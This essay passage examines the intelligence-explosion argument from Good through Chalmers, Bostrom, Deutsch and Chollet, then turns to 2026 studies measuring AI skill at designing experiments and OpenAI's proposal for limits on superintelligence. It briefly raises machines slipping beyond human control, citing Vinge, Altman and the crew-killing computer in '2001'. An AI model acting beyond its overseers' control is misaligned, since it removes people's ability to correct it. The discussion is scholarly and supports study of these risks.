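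In the same essay, Good admitted that machines might only ever retrieve information, translate languages and write music at great speed but without inspiration. He thought it "odds on" that they had no such limit. He also considered why people are not much cleverer than they are. Perhaps a brain with too many neurons becomes impossible to organise, as a business or a country can, and that difficulty would apply to machines too. But he preferred the explanations that a neuron may already be as small as it can be without too much noise, and that a head may be about as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy, a limit that does not apply to computers.

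Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument into the form that later writers quote.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

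Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that people so rarely made this point outside science fiction. People who quote him often leave out the condition about control. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* omits it, although it mentions that Stanley Kubrick consulted Good for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer kills most of a spaceship's crew.

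The argument proves less than James Barrat suggests when he calls it a "simple and elegant proof" in a book excerpt that Gizmodo published. The third step follows from the definition, because a machine that beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. But defining such a machine doesn't show that anyone can build one. The fourth step also needs an assumption that Good did not state, that improvements don't become too hard to find. An ultraintelligent machine might design a successor one per cent better than itself, and the successor might then fail for a century to improve on its own design. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, though in 1962 he had only offered odds that there was no ceiling.

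Good's predicted dates for an ultraintelligent machine were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that people would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was closer about how the machine would work. He expected vast artificial neural circuitry with many parts working in parallel, which describes today's leading models fairly well. He began the 1965 paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. According to Barrat, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

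### Vinge, Moravec and the hardware trend

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought such intelligence might come from computers, networks, people closely linked to machines, or changes to human biology. He based the date largely on the steady progress of computer hardware.

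Vinge based his expectation of a runaway on a comparison with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, since a bad design has to fail in the real world. People can imagine the results of an action, and so discard many bad ideas without trying them. Vinge thought a machine that ran such imagined trials much faster would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. But this works only if the imagined trials are accurate. Ashby faced the same difficulty when he proposed to reform an economy by searching in a model.

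Vinge also thought that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his argument. In Vinge's view, a machine of the kind Good described would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. If so, Good's condition that the machine be docile would be hard to meet.

Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, which was better than most people at some tasks and much worse at others. He had also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so his later date has not yet passed.

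Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated when hardware would match the brain. In a 1998 article he started from the retina, because engineers had programs that did similar work, detecting edges and motion in images. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match a retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put the figure for the whole brain at 10^14 instructions a second. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s. There was no reason for the hardware trend he relied on to stop at the human level, and in *Mind Children* (1988) he had already described machines as descendants that would outgrow humanity.

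Moravec was roughly right about the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, does nearly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, although these are simpler than the instructions he counted. But a fast chip also needs the right program, and he could not predict from the same graph when that program would be written. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore added estimates of how soon neuroscience would show programmers how the brain works. He concluded that superhuman AI was likely in the first third of the twenty-first century. The programs that came closest by 2026 learned from text and practice, and owed little to new discoveries about the brain.

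### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers laid out the argument most carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI, before long.
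2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

He allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the next two. All three hold only "absent defeaters". He used "defeaters" to mean anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create more intelligent ones, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

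Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One was that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to imitate in detail. The other was that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so too. The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks, because people could only ask the question on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, however rarely that happens. Anyone persuaded by Lucas or Penrose will reject the argument from imitating the brain. Still, the premise is much easier to accept now than it was in 2010, even for someone who doubts that machines have already reached the human level.

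The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent results. Having children reliably produces human intelligence, but parents can't extend the method to produce a mind cleverer than any before. Copying a brain has the same drawback, since a better scanner only makes the copy more faithful. Self-play is extendible, at least in Go, where AlphaGo Zero kept improving with a larger network and longer training. So the premise seems fairly safe for the methods developers now use, though it covers only machines slightly more intelligent than the cleverest person.

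How far machines could surpass human ability depends mostly on Chalmers's third premise. His main support for it was a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the machines are more than twice as intelligent as the first after eight generations, and more than a thousand times as intelligent after 73. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. Chalmers recognised that diminishing returns could limit the process in this way, and he had no measurements to rule it out.

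It isn't clear what "10 per cent more intelligent" means, since intelligence has no scale with a true zero, as Ashby's IQ of a million showed. Chalmers replied that the argument can do without a general measure of intelligence, as long as machines have some capacity that helps them increase that same capacity and whose growth tends to improve their other abilities. This answers the objection about measurement, but machines might still become extremely good at designing AI systems without becoming much better at medicine or diplomacy.

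### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a machine could surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, as people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

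He also listed physical differences between brains and electronic hardware.

| | Human brain | Electronic hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of each element | A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second | A processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of signals | At most about 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light, with optical links |
| Number of elements | Just under 100 billion neurons, which have to fit in a skull | As many as builders can afford and power |
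| Working memory | About four or five chunks | As much as builders supply |

In a hundredth of a second, a nerve signal can travel a little over a metre and light can travel 3,000 kilometres. Parts of a machine could therefore be in different countries and still communicate about as quickly as parts of one brain. The owners of a trained program can also copy it exactly, edit it, and share what one copy has learned with the rest. This gives the machines Turing imagined, which would learn by talking to one another, an advantage over people that he had not explained.

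Bostrom's comparison shows only that evolution did not use the fastest available parts. The table doesn't show that a computer thinks ten million times faster than a person, because a neuron does more each time it fires than a processor does in one cycle, and billions of neurons work at once. Bostrom pointed out that a human-like mind running a million times faster could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

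Vinge had already asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. Presumably it would not, so speed multiplies the abilities a mind already has without necessarily adding new ones. Bostrom nevertheless thought that each of the three kinds of superintelligence would lead to the others, since any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the rest. That seems plausible if the machine starts from human ability, because people already do AI research.

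### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any kind of mind is above the human one. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to create an explanation of anything that has one. Universal machines differ from one another only in speed and memory, and Deutsch thinks that human minds, unlike dogs' minds, are universal in a similar way.

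On this view, a machine that could explain anything would be a person, whatever it was made of. If an explanation were too long for a human brain to hold, people could write it down, work through it in pieces, or increase their own memory and speed. Deutsch thinks that believing in things only a superior mind could understand is much like believing in the supernatural, because it means accepting that part of the world cannot be understood through reason.

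Universality of computation doesn't establish all of this. It shows that a person with enough paper could carry out any program by hand, but not that the person would understand what the program does. A mathematician who spent eight hours a day checking the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, at ten seconds a line, would need about 16 years and might still not understand why the hypothesis is true. Deutsch could fairly reply that mathematicians will probably find a shorter explanation, and that nobody has given an example of something people could never understand.

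Even if Deutsch is right, his argument leaves room for machines far more capable than people. A machine that did a thousand years of work in a day would be superior only in speed, but it would still far outdo people who competed with it at science or war, even if they could in principle reach the same results in a thousand years. Deutsch and Bostrom disagree about whether quality superintelligence is possible, but they need not disagree about the other two kinds.

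People who kept up with machines by adding hardware to their own minds, as Deutsch suggests, would be accepting Good's point that unaided brains had fallen behind. Vinge counted such people as one form of superhuman intelligence.

### Chollet on settings and bottlenecks

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, disputed the idea of runaway machine intelligence in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that a brain's intelligence depends on the body and way of life for which it is specialised. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. Most of what a clever person can do also comes from language, books, tools and other people. Chollet noted that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things, and that many great scientists have had scores that were ordinary for their profession. He concluded that a machine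 with a better brain would still depend on its circumstances.

He is right that a mind needs a suitable setting, but a machine can have one, since it can read what people have written and use their instruments. The comparison of IQs is also less relevant than it seems, because all human brains have nearly the same design. A chimpanzee that grows up in a human home has most of the advantages of that setting but never learns physics. Differences between brains can therefore matter a great deal, even if those between scientists' brains don't.

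Chollet's second argument is harder to answer. No person has ever designed a mind cleverer than his own. Civilisation improves its abilities slowly, through the work of billions of people. Chollet treated science as an example of a self-improving system, since new discoveries give scientists better instruments and computers, which ought to make later discoveries easier. Yet the number of scientists has grown exponentially while progress, in his view, has remained roughly linear, because scientists solve the easy problems first and larger groups are harder to coordinate. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found supporting evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chip makers had long doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

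This is good evidence against assuming that self-improvement must accelerate. But machines could go far beyond people without an intelligence explosion. If copies of a machine supplied the growing research effort that Chollet says progress needs, steady progress over fifty years might produce the same machine that Good expected much sooner.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) had already restated Good's argument as a question about how much more intelligence a machine gets back when it invests some of its intelligence in improving itself. Yudkowsky thought these returns were likely to be high enough for an explosion, while Chollet thought they would shrink, and Good's definition is compatible with either view.

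### Limits that bind every mind

In one sense there is a ceiling. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the theoretical limit of intelligence using a score devised by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Imagine every environment that a computer could simulate, each of which rewards an agent for what it does. The agent's score is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V,

where V is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment and K is the length of the shortest program that simulates that environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every program which could explain what it has observed, gets the highest possible score by definition. No computer can run AIXI, so any machine that people build will fall short of it. But the definition doesn't tell us how close a person comes, or how close a real machine could.

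How close people come to the best possible performance varies greatly from task to task. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine will ever play it better. People had studied Go for centuries, but AlphaGo Zero showed that even the best players were still far from perfect play. Before a machine surpasses people at a task, it is often impossible to tell how much better than them a machine could be.

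Speed alone helps little with problems like Ashby's combination lock without clicks. If each dial has two settings, a machine a million times faster can open a lock with only about 20 more dials in the same time. Similarly, in a system where small errors double every day, instruments a thousand times more precise extend useful forecasts by only about ten days. A cleverer mind may find a better way to search, but it can't get a precise forecast from measurements that don't contain the information.

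Experiments take time as well. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug prevents deaths over five years has to wait five years, unless an earlier sign predicts those deaths. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012, after building a powerful enough collider. More intelligence might have produced the collider sooner, but thinking alone would not have shown that the particle existed. In a note to Good's 1962 essay, an editor similarly warned that some problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

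These limits make it less certain that machines would leave human scientists behind in every field, as Good imagined, because a machine's advantage would be smaller wherever progress has to wait for experiments. But the limits hold people back too, so they give no reason to think that human ability is near the maximum possible. A machine could still waste fewer experiments than people do.

### Measuring the step to self-improvement

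By 2026 AI systems were already helping to design their successors, so researchers could test parts of Good's argument. Good had claimed that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) found that it might not if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the work becomes a bottleneck.

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. If a 1 per cent improvement in existing algorithms leads to more than a 1 per cent increase in the rate of new discoveries, progress accelerates without any additional people or computer chips. If it leads to less, progress slows down unless people add more resources. In traditional industries the increase has been well below 1 per cent, as Chollet would expect.

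For AI, they measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. They calculated that Good's explosion would require a one-point rise to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much the tools helped, they estimated that the actual figure had been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though it was rising. The condition therefore did not hold, but it might before long. They stressed that the data were very uncertain.

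A runaway could also stop soon after it started. Suppose training a model requires two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper but can't improve the other. The total cost falls by just under half, and further work on the first process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI systems design experiments, one of the skills needed for self-improvement. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems, on topics such as selecting training data. A model acting as researcher described an experiment in words, a separate coding agent ran it on one H100 chip and reported the result, and the researcher decided what to try next. Each attempt could use the chip for up to 40 hours. At least two of 24 human experts tried each problem under the same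 conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

One study measured a researcher's skill by how much computing they needed to reach a given score. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time and the model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient. GPT-4, from 2023, was about 3 per cent as efficient as the expert. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since.

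This supports Good's assumption that designing machines is an intellectual activity like any other, at which a machine can overtake people. It doesn't show that the models are improving themselves without help, since people chose the problems and supplied a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although four problems were too few to measure the drop reliably. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, had improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of recent acceleration. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The best human researchers measured how much results varied from run to run, while one leading model rarely repeated an experiment.

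Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model classify 540 of the final solutions according to whether they followed a known recipe, combined known methods, modified one, or contained something that did not exist in the literature. None contained anything new to the literature. The human experts' solutions didn't either. Of the experts' solutions, 20 per cent followed known recipes, 72 per cent combined known methods and 8 per cent modified one. The result is therefore not strong evidence that machines can't originate anything. The problems may not have called for invention, or 40 hours on one chip may not have been enough for it.

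Choosing which problems to work on is a separate skill, and models seem to be weaker at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The model Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher and 50 per cent for guessing. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), six models read the research literature up to 2025 and made more than 90,000 proposals for what to study next. The proposals often matched the broad directions that researchers followed in 2026, but seldom the specific approaches. Both studies treat human choices as the correct answer, so a machine with better judgement than the researchers would still lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

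Jaffe and Sherburn added their result to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, which had left out the benefit of better-designed experiments. With that benefit included, progress would sustain itself over most of the range of likely values, but only if AI ran all the experiments and laboratories spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under more favourable assumptions. Jaffe and Sherburn called such calculations naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The trend has lasted less than a year, so it is weak evidence for a coming intelligence explosion, though Good had less evidence in 1965.

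### OpenAI's proposal for a limit

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far machines may exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints Altman's explanation that AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

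They assumed that machines had no built-in limit near the human level. Their belief is not evidence, and a company that sells AI benefits when people think its products could become so powerful. But OpenAI had also acted on its concern to its own disadvantage. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. A week before the proposal, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for common limits in an essay. Mint reports that he also warned there that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027.

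Good wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine early and hoped that it would tell them how to control it. Altman and Brockman, by contrast, want developers to show that they can monitor each machine before anyone builds a more capable one, a requirement that would be a "defeater" in Chalmers's terms.

A limit of this kind needs a measure, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, and lower is better. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation to a model's IQ. But language models already predict the next word better than people do, so perplexity can show which of two models is ahead but not how far either has gone beyond human intelligence. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should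 be.
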